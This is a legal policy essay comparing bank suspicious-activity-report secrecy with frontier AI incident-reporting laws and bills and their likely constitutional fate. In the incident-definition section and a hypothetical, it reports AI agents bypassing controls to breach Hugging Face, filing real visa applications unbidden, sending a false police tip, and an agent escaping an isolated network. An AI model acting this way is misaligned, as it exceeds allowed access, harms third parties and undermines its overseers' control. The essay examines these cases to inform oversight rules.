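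Two years later, in *John Doe, Inc. v. Mukasey*, the Second Circuit held that the gag orders were partly unconstitutional, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court finds Patriot Act gag orders unconstitutional*. The court still allowed gag orders, but it required the government to justify them in court if a recipient objected, and it told judges not to treat the FBI's word as conclusive. The panel considered grand juries a weak comparison because they by nature call for secrecy, while an FBI request may or may not.

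Congress changed the law in 2015, partly in response. The FBI now has to reconsider each gag when the investigation closes and three years after it began. In 2017, the Ninth Circuit upheld the revised system under strict scrutiny, finding the rule narrowly tailored to protect national security, according to Justia's *Under Seal v. Sessions* (2017). It also concluded that the law gave recipients the procedural safeguards the Constitution might require for a prior restraint.

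#### Twitter's totals

In *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), Twitter wanted to publish exactly how many national security letters and surveillance orders it had received in the second half of 2013. The government would allow only broad ranges, arguing that foreign adversaries could use exact numbers to learn which platforms to avoid. The Ninth Circuit read the classified evidence and concluded that the restriction would survive even strict scrutiny. It did not require the special safeguards that apply to censorship schemes, because Twitter knew the numbers only through confidential dealings with the government.

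### How the SAR rule compares

| | Grand jury witness | FBI letter | Twitter's totals | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who created the information? | The witness | The FBI | The government, through its requests | The bank, because the law required it |
| How long does the ban last? | Permanently | Until the FBI or a court lifts it, with set dates for review | While the figures are classified | Permanently |
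| Does a judge review it? | Only if the witness sues | Yes, if the recipient objects | Yes, after Twitter sued | No special procedure |
| Does it cover one report or all? | All testimony | One letter, after the FBI identifies a danger | Totals for six months | Every SAR |
| Result | Struck down | Upheld after changes | Upheld | No ruling found |

The SAR rule restricts less speech than Florida's law in one important way. Florida's law made it risky for Smith to publish facts he had discovered himself. The SAR rule does not stop the florist's bank from discussing the deposits, and requires silence only about the report, which would not exist without the BSA.

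The bank can reply that it wrote the SAR itself. A company that receives an FBI letter learns a government secret, but a bank that files a SAR may hear nothing back. *Butterworth* protected Smith's right to disclose what he had told the authorities, and a bank seeking to publish its own SAR would be asking for almost the same right. On this point, *Butterworth*, a grand jury case, is a better match than the FBI cases, and it favors the bank.

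#### The reasons for secrecy

The government's strongest argument is that a customer who learns of a report may move the money, destroy records or flee. A bank usually cannot tell whether investigators are interested in its report, so it cannot easily judge when disclosure is safe.

A uniform rule also prevents a bank's silence from revealing that it filed a SAR. If a bank could assure most of its customers that it had not reported them, a refusal to comment would alert the rest. Rehnquist's point that a nervous witness was free to keep quiet therefore applies less well to a bank with millions of customers. The risk of alerting reported customers helps to justify even the ban on saying that no SAR exists, which might otherwise look excessive.

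FinCEN also argues that banks would report less fully if customers could read the reports. That seems plausible but needs more support, since filing is compulsory and banks are already immune from lawsuits over what they report. The risk of violence is a better reason for secrecy, because legal immunity doesn't protect a teller from a customer who learns that the teller reported the activity.

Protecting innocent people is the weakest of the four reasons. SARs contain unproven suspicions, and publishing them could ruin someone who has done nothing wrong. But *Butterworth* held that reputation alone was not enough, and this concern does not explain why the bank cannot tell the person it reported, a rule that kept Gregory from seeing an accusation against her.

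#### The weaknesses of a permanent ban

The SAR secrecy rule applies automatically to every report, even if nobody ever investigates it. The rule still applies in full when a report is ten years old and the customer has died. The FBI, by contrast, has to identify a specific danger before it imposes a gag and has to reconsider the gag later.

Officials cannot review millions of SARs one by one, but under the approach in *Mukasey*, the government would have to justify secrecy only when someone asked to speak, and few banks probably would. Congress could also let the ban lapse after a fixed period unless investigators extended it. Because these alternatives exist, the government would have trouble showing under strict scrutiny that a permanent ban was the least restrictive way to protect its investigations.

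The effect on public debate is more mixed. FinCEN distinguishes statistics and general discussion from information that could tip off a customer, so a bank can apparently criticize the system and may be able to publish how many SARs it files. In that respect it has more freedom than Twitter had. But it cannot describe a particular report to show that the system wastes money or harms innocent people. An employee also cannot tell the public that a bank repeatedly reported a customer and kept taking the customer's money, the kind of conduct the FinCEN Files exposed. BuzzFeed News, which published the leaks, credits them with helping to pass new laws against money laundering.

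#### Which challenge might succeed

A facial challenge would probably fail, because the rule has many valid applications and few judges would want to give banks a general right to warn customers about new reports. A bank or former employee who wanted to discuss an old SAR from a closed investigation would have a much better case. They could rely on *Butterworth* and ask to speak about that report alone. A court that agreed could follow the Second Circuit and require the government to justify continued secrecy on request, while leaving the rest of the rule in place.

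Banks have little reason to bring that case. Secrecy spares them arguments with customers, and a bank that publicized its reports might lose business. Customers have more reason to object, but they usually do not know that a report exists.

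## Which comparable duties do AI laws and bills place on frontier developers?

Three states have passed laws that make frontier developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but only California's was in force in early December 2026. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's main duties start in 2028. Congress has considered similar bills without passing one. Like the BSA, these measures combine reports to the government with internal programs. They differ in that they often require firms to publish information and mostly concern a firm's own systems rather than its customers.

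### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The law is about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

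A large developer has to:

- publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks, follow that framework and review it every year
- publish a report on each new model, with summaries of its risk assessments
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months
- report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger
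- keep anything it redacts from a published document for five years.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish a simpler report on each model. But the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that concealed an incident would not face it.

An incident report can be very short, with the date, a plain description, whether the incident involved internal use, and why it qualifies for reporting. Explaining why it qualifies takes some judgment, as filing a SAR does. The California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public records law, though officials may share them with other state agencies and the federal government. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce an annual summary that does not identify the developers.

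### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. It creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

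Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, into law on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The law firm Akerman says the act's core requirements start on January 1, 2028, and estimates that it covers perhaps a dozen companies.

SB 315 uses California's revenue threshold and much the same definition of an incident, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Its maximum fines match New York's. Its main innovation is a yearly audit, in which an independent auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law. The auditor gets whatever access the work reasonably requires. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

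OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law, while several technology trade groups opposed it. One group objected that Illinois had no standards or qualified evaluators for such audits. Akerman agrees that the audit market is immature. That is a serious practical problem, though the 2028 start date gives auditors some time to develop standards.

### The federal bills

No federal law generally requires developers to disclose dangerous model behavior, as Reuters reporters Merken and Scarcella explained in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026). Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. But a company that sees alarming behavior in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if nobody loses data or money.

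The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would fill much of this gap. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill divides developers into three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below it.

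| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model above the 10²⁶ threshold | Publish a report on each new model; report incidents |
| Large | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly audit; summarize internal-use risks every three months; register with the Commerce Department |
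| Very large | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed outside organization to assess its safety measures continuously |

Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement about an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation, but each day would count as a separate violation. A report filed 20 days late could cost up to $20 million, compared with $1 million in California.

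Registration resembles the Corporate Transparency Act's ownership reports. A privately held developer would have to name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, whereas that law's threshold is 25 percent.

Beyond reporting, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals possible. Willfully violating an order could bring up to ten years in prison.

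The AI Incident Reporting Act, a second and narrower House bill, was introduced on June 25, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Developers would have seven days to report incidents to the Commerce Department, which would have to inform Congress of the most dangerous ones within 48 hours, according to *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Fines could reach $2 million.

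Neither bill has advanced far. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

#### The White House and Amodei's proposal

The executive branch has moved faster than Congress, but with less clear legal force. In October 2026, a White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The task force put a senior defense official in charge of designing the process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. Reuters had found no general disclosure law a month earlier, so the demand for disclosure probably depends more on developers' cooperation than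 on penalties.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined stricter legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His proposal, which is not yet a bill, includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the labs. It would also let the government block risky training, and it might require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The assessments and evaluators resemble a program duty, but the power to block training has no counterpart among the four BSA duties.

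### What counts as an incident

Developers' reporting duties depend on how the law defines an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organization.

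The wording of SB 53 makes that position understandable. It counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if this causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can qualify without injuring anyone, but only if its behavior shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Illinois uses the same tests, so its shorter deadline would probably have made no difference.

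The U.S. House of Representatives bill drops the injury requirement for loss of control and for theft of a model. Under that bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach within 72 hours, although the bill does not define "loss of control". The AI Incident Reporting Act would probably cover the breach too, since developers would have to report attempts to evade control or gain unauthorized access, according to InternetUA.

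The voluntary federal practices are also broader than the state laws. As Hoefer explains, they cover significant actions that nobody instructed an agent to take and that compromise its operator's controls, even if no outsider is affected. They also cover near misses. In Hoefer's example, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Nobody was hurt, so California's law would not normally require a report, but the incident fits the federal description well.

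A short reporting deadline also helps little if the developer is slow to notice the problem. In July, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. California's 15 days start when a developer discovers an incident, and the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours start when it learns enough to reasonably believe one has happened. Neither deadline would have started in July. The 30-day deadline for SARs also starts only at detection, but the BSA requires banks to monitor transactions, which makes it harder for them to avoid reporting by not looking.

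### How the duties compare with the BSA

The table covers the main duties but not emergency powers. A dash means that the descriptions cited above do not mention that duty for that law or bill.

| Law or bill | Records | Reports | Program | Secrecy | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSA (in force) | Customer identities and transactions, usually for five years | Cash over $10,000; suspicious activity, normally within 30 days | Controls, compliance officer, training and testing | Firm may not reveal a SAR | None |
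| California SB 53 (in force) | Redacted material, for five years | Incidents within 15 days; internal-use risks about every three months | Safety framework; channel for staff concerns | None | Framework; report on each new model |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | — | Incidents within 72 hours | Safety framework | — | Framework |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2028) | — | Incidents within 72 hours | Safety framework; yearly audit | — | Framework; model reports; redacted audit |
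| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Redacted material and assessment files, for five years; audit reports for longer | Incidents within 72 hours; internal-use risks about every three months; ownership | Safety framework; yearly audit; continuous assessment for the largest firms | None | Framework; model reports; redacted audits and assessments |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | — | Incidents within seven days | — | — | — |

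#### Publication and secrecy

Large AI developers must publish their safety frameworks on their websites, whereas banks only have to show their compliance programs to examiners. Akerman compares the Illinois law with federal securities law because Illinois requires disclosure and leaves the public to judge. Securities law is a closer comparison than the BSA for the published documents, but not for the incident reports, which go to officials in confidence.

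The confidentiality rules also differ. The BSA bars a bank from discussing its suspicious activity reports, while SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act restrict what officials may do with incident reports but leave the developer free to discuss its own. California goes further and prohibits a developer from stopping employees who work on safety from warning the state attorney general or federal authorities about a substantial danger, or punishing them for it.

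The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act expressly exempts the outside organizations' assessments from freedom-of-information requests. For incident reports, it only requires the Under Secretary to limit access and guard against leaks, so a developer might have to rely on the general exemptions for trade secrets and similar information.

#### Reports about the firm itself

A SAR describes a bank's suspicions about a customer, while an AI incident report usually describes a failure in the developer's own product. Some incident reports will involve outsiders, such as a user who got help with a weapon or a hacker who stole a model, but they will also concern the developer's safeguards.

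SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act give developers nothing like the immunity banks have for suspicious activity reports, which affects how willing firms are to be candid. The FRONTIER Act does largely shield the licensed organizations that assess developers. Hoefer warns that a frank report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what a company knew and when. GovAI recommends testing legal protections for developers that report early. Copying the banks' immunity would be a mistake, because it could prevent people injured by a model from suing the company responsible. A narrower rule could limit the use of the report itself as evidence while letting the injured person prove the same facts in other ways.

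#### Records and programs

The AI laws require much less recordkeeping than the BSA. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act mainly require a developer to keep documents it prepares for publication or assessment, and do not expressly require it to log what its models do. The voluntary federal practices include keeping tamper-resistant logs, and GovAI wants lawmakers to specify which data developers must keep. Without such a rule, a developer could report an incident on time and still be unable to explain it.

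The requirements for programs vary more. California lets a developer design its own framework and penalizes it for not following that framework. Illinois adds an outside check on compliance. Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, the Commerce Department would set minimum standards for frameworks. The organizations assessing the largest developers would judge whether their safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. This bill comes closest to BSA supervision, in which examiners also look at whether a program works in practice.

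#### Coverage and state law

The BSA covers jewelers and small check-cashing shops, while the AI laws apply mainly to a few very large companies. This spares small firms the kind of burden that the $200 border order imposed, but leaves some risks unaddressed. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite University of Toronto research showing that publicly available models running on local computers could power a self-spreading computer worm. They call for independent incident reporting that also covers open models and AI agents.

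The BSA is also a single federal system, while a developer may soon have to report the same incident to three states. California and Illinois allow their agencies to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of their own. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. It would probably displace most of the three state laws.

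### Identity checks for computing power

The proposal that borrows most directly from bank regulation would apply to companies that rent out computing power, not to AI developers as such. In 2023, GovAI published this proposal, by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, for "know-your-customer" checks, the term banks use for identifying their customers. Cloud providers would verify who was renting enough capacity to train a frontier model, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government.

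In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a related but narrower rule. It would have required U.S. cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained large AI models that could assist malicious cyber activity. A year later, the department had not adopted the rule.

These proposals are closer to the BSA than the incident-reporting laws are, because one firm would report on another. A cloud provider, like a bank, has a contract with the customer, collects payment and can measure how much the customer uses. It may know little about what the customer is using the computing power for, since the same chips can train a language model or run a weather simulation. A report based on the amount of computing power would resemble a CTR. If providers also had to judge whether a customer's project was dangerous, the report would be more like a SAR, and they would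 often have less information than a bank does.

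## Would the same reasoning uphold reporting duties on frontier AI developers?

A duty to report a model's dangerous behavior would probably survive a constitutional challenge, because the developer would be giving facts about its own product to an agency. Whether a duty to report dangerous users would survive is much harder to predict, because it would expose private conversations, which the Supreme Court has never treated like bank records. That duty would be especially vulnerable if the law also made developers search for suspects.

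### A model that acts without permission

Suppose a developer tests an AI agent on an isolated network. The agent finds a way onto the internet and copies files from another company's server, though nobody asked it to. Federal law gives the developer 72 hours to report to an agency, on a confidential form, when this happened, what the agent did, which systems it reached and whether the developer has stopped it.

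The example resembles the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Lawmakers cited that breach when they introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

#### The Fourth Amendment claim

A court would assess the developer's claim under the *Morton Salt* test of authority, definiteness and relevance. Authority is easy to show if Congress writes the duty into a statute. It would be much less clear if an agency relied on an older, general power, as FinCEN did in the case it lost over home purchases.

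One drawback of putting the duty in a statute is that a court would have to judge Congress's own wording. The *Shultz* majority avoided this by reviewing only Treasury's regulations.

Definiteness is the hardest part of the test here. A bank can easily tell whether a deposit exceeds $10,000, but developers could disagree about whether an agent "acted dangerously". Congress could reduce the problem by listing specific events, such as entering a computer system without permission or disabling monitoring software. The list would not have to be complete. A California law on training data requires a "high-level summary", followed by a list of topics, and a federal judge thought even a partial list probably made the law clear enough, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He was applying the due process rule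 against vague laws, but the concern about fair notice is much the same.

Relevance would rarely be in doubt, because an agency that oversees dangerous models needs to know what they do. The number of reports could still be a problem. If a developer's agents disobeyed minor instructions 1,000 times a day and each report took 24 minutes, FinCEN's estimate for a currency transaction report (CTR), the paperwork would take 400 hours a day. A large developer could automate much of that work, so it would have less reason to complain than a check casher. But most of the reports would be useless to the agency. A seriousness threshold would exclude minor incidents, as the $10,000 threshold excluded smaller transactions in *Shultz*.

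A developer might also cite *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). The Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they were punished for refusing it. In that case, officers could arrive at any hour and choose which hotel to inspect. A form that every developer files after a defined event gives officials much less room for harassment, but Congress could remove most of the constitutional risk by letting developers contest a demand before fines begin to accumulate.

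In one respect, the government's case would be stronger than it was in 1974. The banks had to report on their customers, but a developer would be reporting on its own system, much as Morton Salt had to report on its own prices. Developers have no equivalent of deposit insurance, but the *Shultz* majority relied on deposit insurance only to answer the complaint about the cost of keeping records. An incorporated developer also could not refuse to report on the ground that the facts might incriminate it.

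#### The compelled speech claim

Three features help explain the earlier cases on compelled speech: whether a report contains facts or opinions, who receives it, and what it is about. All three favor the government in this example, because the form collects facts about what happened, only the agency sees it, and the subject is the behavior of software.

Small changes to the reporting form could weaken the government's position. If developers had to state how likely a model was to cause a catastrophe, they would be making a prediction. If the "dangerous" act was the model's speech, such as an answer that officials considered extremist, the report would look more like the content-moderation reports in *X Corp.* Under California's SB 53, developers are asked to explain why an incident qualifies for reporting. That takes some judgment, but no more than Oregon required when it asked drug companies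 for the reasons behind a price increase, which Koh treated as a request for historical facts.

Keeping reports confidential could make a reporting duty harder to defend. Courts in the Ninth Circuit have upheld several reporting laws by classifying the reports as commercial speech, on the theory that they help people decide what to buy or invest in. A confidential incident report doesn't inform those decisions, so a court that followed *X Corp.* literally might conclude that the report was not commercial speech and apply strict scrutiny, even though having to publish the report would burden the developer more.

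Courts can avoid this odd result by following *Sindel* and *Full Value*, which treated factual reports to an agency as ordinary regulation. Even if courts applied strict scrutiny, the incident report would be more likely to survive than a CTR, because most CTRs describe lawful deposits, while each incident report would describe something that had gone wrong. The usual alternatives are also weak, since voluntary reporting fails when a company most wants to hide a problem, and government testing would not detect an incident inside a company's network.

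#### Published assessments of contested risks

A law that made the same developer publish an assessment of its model's catastrophic risks would be harder to defend. The best evidence is the Ninth Circuit's November 2026 ruling on California's climate laws, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. The court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, partly because no company had to "assign moral significance to its emissions" (quoted in WilmerHale, *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026). California also had studies showing that such mandatory reporting had cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent.

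The law on climate-related financial risk fared worse. It required companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to say how climate change should affect their strategy. Morrison Foerster explains that the court saw these disclosures as value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject, made within a framework chosen by the state. The court applied strict scrutiny and thought California could have encouraged voluntary disclosure instead.

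Assessing catastrophic AI risk also involves predictions, and experts disagree about how to make them. Scientific disagreement can count against a required warning even when the subject is not especially political. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) contrasts court rulings on product warnings. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a warning about radiation from cell phones carried in a pocket. But courts later rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disputed the risks.

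The comparison with climate risk is limited because a developer that assesses its model is describing its own product, while a company that assesses climate risk has to predict what governments, courts and customers will do. Part of an AI risk assessment can also be purely factual, such as a report that a model correctly answered 150 of 200 biology questions. The developer gives an opinion when it has to say whether that score makes a catastrophe likely.

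The *Sanchez* ruling is also less secure than a final judgment, because a divided panel decided only who would probably win. The district court still has to consider whether the rest of the emissions law can remain in force without the invalid part. But the ruling gives legislators a good reason to require test methods and results in public documents and to ask for forecasts only in confidential reports. That would not remove every objection, because the reports in *NetChoice* were confidential and the court still objected to requiring opinions in them.

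### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The first major test of an AI disclosure law concerns training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of the data behind any generative AI system they offer to Californians, even if the system is free. The summary must cover twelve topics, such as the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it contains personal information. Unlike SB 53, the law has no minimum company size.

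xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok and is now called SpaceXAI, sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the first summaries were due. xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* asked the federal court for the Central District of California to block enforcement against the company. xAI argued that California was compelling it to speak, that the law was too vague, and that publishing its trade secrets would take its property without compensation.

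#### The March 2026 ruling

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026. He decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they would help people compare AI models. For example, someone choosing a model for medical questions might want to know whether its developer had trained it on medical data.

xAI argued that California's real aim was to expose bias in the data and so influence what its models say. Bernal found nothing in the law to support this. As The Volokh Conspiracy shows, the language about bias that xAI relied on came from a labor federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator. He accepted that some people might use the summaries to avoid models they considered politically biased, but thought consumers were entitled to do so.

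Bernal then had to choose between two tests for commercial speech. The more lenient one, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), allows the government to compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures if they are reasonably related to its interest and not unduly burdensome. He was inclined to think the summaries met that description, but he applied ordinary intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has mostly used *Zauderer* for misleading advertisements.

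Under that test, he thought it implausible that no consumer could use the summaries. But he also thought further evidence might show that they had little value or that the law demanded too much. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, which is less than the likelihood of success that an injunction requires. He therefore denied the injunction without ruling that the law is constitutional.

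The decision gives only moderate support to other AI reporting laws. It treats information about how a company built its model as factual and useful, which helps any law that requires plain details. But Bernal relied on the summaries' value to consumers, who would not see the confidential incident form in the first example.

#### The appeal

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law remains in force, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeal ends.

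xAI wants strict scrutiny. It says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California answers that the law asks only for general descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a particular trade secret it would have to reveal. xAI has already published a summary that names broad groups of data, such as public internet data, which makes the claim about trade secrets less convincing. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked where the state's power to demand information would end. California needs a good answer, because consumers might find almost any fact about a company interesting.

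The state told the court in July that the law served "an important governmental interest" in transparency (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, also supports the law, arguing that transparency helps people make informed decisions as citizens as well as consumers (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). This broader reason is a good one for passing such a law, but it could be awkward to give in court, because a disclosure looks less like commercial speech the more it serves public debate.

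Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad win for xAI could weaken the public disclosure rules in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, though it also quotes opponents of the suit who think xAI will probably lose. The court could also rule for xAI on narrower grounds, such as that AB 2013 is vague or takes trade secrets, which would matter much less to laws with different wording. xAI has also challenged AB 2013 only as it applies to xAI, whereas the Ninth Circuit in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) allowed a facial challenge because the law in that case raised the same free speech issues for every social media company.

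If the court instead adopted the lenient *Zauderer* test, factual disclosures would be fairly safe throughout the circuit. Challengers could still argue that published forecasts of catastrophic risk were controversial.

#### Suits against other AI laws

No company appears to have challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 in court. The absence of suits is weak evidence that the laws are constitutional, because the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law.

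xAI did sue Colorado in April 2026 over a law that required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that the company called building a model an "expressive act" and said the law would force it to change its training data to suit the state's views. The U.S. Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) counts this as the first win for the department's AI Litigation Task Force.

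The Colorado case is a poor guide to reporting duties because xAI objected to a rule about how its models should behave. Akerman draws the same contrast with SB 315, which does not prescribe what models should output. A developer can report a security breach without changing its model's outputs.

### A user who seems to be making a weapon

In the second example, a user spends three weeks asking a chatbot how to grow a dangerous bacterium and how to buy equipment without attracting attention, and the law requires the developer to send the FBI the user's name and the relevant conversations within 24 hours. SB 53 would not normally require this, since nobody has been hurt and the model has not acted on its own.

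Some companies already report such users by choice. OpenAI said in August 2025 that human reviewers examine conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others, and that it may refer imminent threats to the police. This practice drew scrutiny after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account the previous June but had not told the police, because it had not seen a credible and imminent threat. It later said it would have reported the account under its revised criteria. Canadian politicians called for a legal standard.

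In the United States, such a standard would work like the duty to file suspicious activity reports (SARs), except that developers would report conversations instead of transactions, a difference that affects almost every step of the analysis.

#### Are conversations with a chatbot private?

Under *Miller*, bank customers have no Fourth Amendment interest in their banks' records. The government could argue that the same is true of chatbot users, and that its case is stronger than it would be for phone calls. A telephone company only carries its customers' calls, but the developer's own system receives each message and writes the reply. The user has chosen to tell the company something, just as a bank customer tells a teller where cash came from.

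A company's terms of service could strengthen this argument. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan held that attorney–client privilege did not protect a defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data. Privilege and the Fourth Amendment have different rules, but a court could also consider the policy when deciding how much privacy a user could reasonably expect.

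Users can start with the wording of *Miller*, where Justice Powell described checks as "not confidential communications but negotiable instruments". A conversation about an illness or a failing marriage is much closer to a confidential communication. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that investigators needed a warrant to obtain about 27,000 emails from an internet provider. The provider's ability to read the emails did not end their owner's privacy, just as a landlord's right to enter an apartment does not end a tenant's. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* also show that the Supreme Court will protect some sensitive records that a company holds.

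Neither side's comparison is perfect. An AI developer is in a sense the recipient of a user's messages, whereas an email provider passes them to someone else. But people often use chatbots as they would a diary or a search engine, and no employee sees most of what they write. Courts will probably protect the contents of these conversations generally, because otherwise officials could read them in bulk without a warrant. The terms of service could still matter, because *Warshak* left open whether a provider could reserve such broad rights to inspect messages that its users would have no reasonable expectation of privacy.

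#### Commerce and literature

The *Shultz* majority's remark that the foreign reports were "about commerce, not literature" helped the government in 1974. The same distinction would help the user if developers had to report chatbot conversations, because these can cover politics, religion, health and reading. Justice Douglas feared that officials would learn about those subjects from a person's checks.

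The government could reply that it wants only conversations about biological weapons. That is a fair point if the law covers specific plans, but a much weaker one if it covers any conversation that "suggests" such work, because novelists, students and vaccine researchers may ask some of the same questions as a terrorist. A mistaken report about a novelist could give the FBI the draft of a novel, which is more revealing than the unusual payments described in a suspicious activity report about an innocent bank customer.

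Mistakes are hard to avoid because real suspects are rare. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are trying to make a biological weapon, and a monitoring system flags 99 of them. If it also flagged one in every 1,000 innocent users, it would flag about 100,000 innocent people, roughly 1,000 for each real suspect. Human reviewers could remove many of these mistakes, but only by reading the conversations.

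#### When a developer becomes the government's agent

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government and people acting for it, not private companies acting for themselves. Whether a bank is acting for the government makes no difference to its customers' claims, because *Miller* held that customers have no protected interest in the bank's records. If users do have a protected interest in their conversations with an AI model, their claims would depend largely on whether the developer is acting for the government.

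The closest rulings concern online providers that find images of child sexual abuse. Federal law, 18 U.S.C. 2258A, requires a provider that learns of such images to report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. The law expressly does not require providers to monitor their users or search for the images. Many companies search anyway, usually by comparing each file's digital fingerprint with those of known images.

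Appeals courts have mostly rejected defendants' argument that the reporting duty turns these companies into government agents. In *United States v. Stevenson* (2013), the Eighth Circuit held that a duty to report did not make AOL a government agent when it chose to scan its users' files. Companies have their own reasons to keep such images off their services, and the law lets them decide whether to search.

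A law that required developers to monitor every conversation would almost certainly make that monitoring a government search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that allowed private railroads to test workers for drugs but did not order them to. It still treated the tests as government searches, because the rules removed legal obstacles to testing and made clear that the government wanted the results. An order to monitor would go further than the strong encouragement in *Skinner*.

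| What the law requires | Probable result if conversations are protected |
|---|---|
| Report threats that the developer learns about through its own monitoring | The search is private, and the duty has a good chance of surviving |
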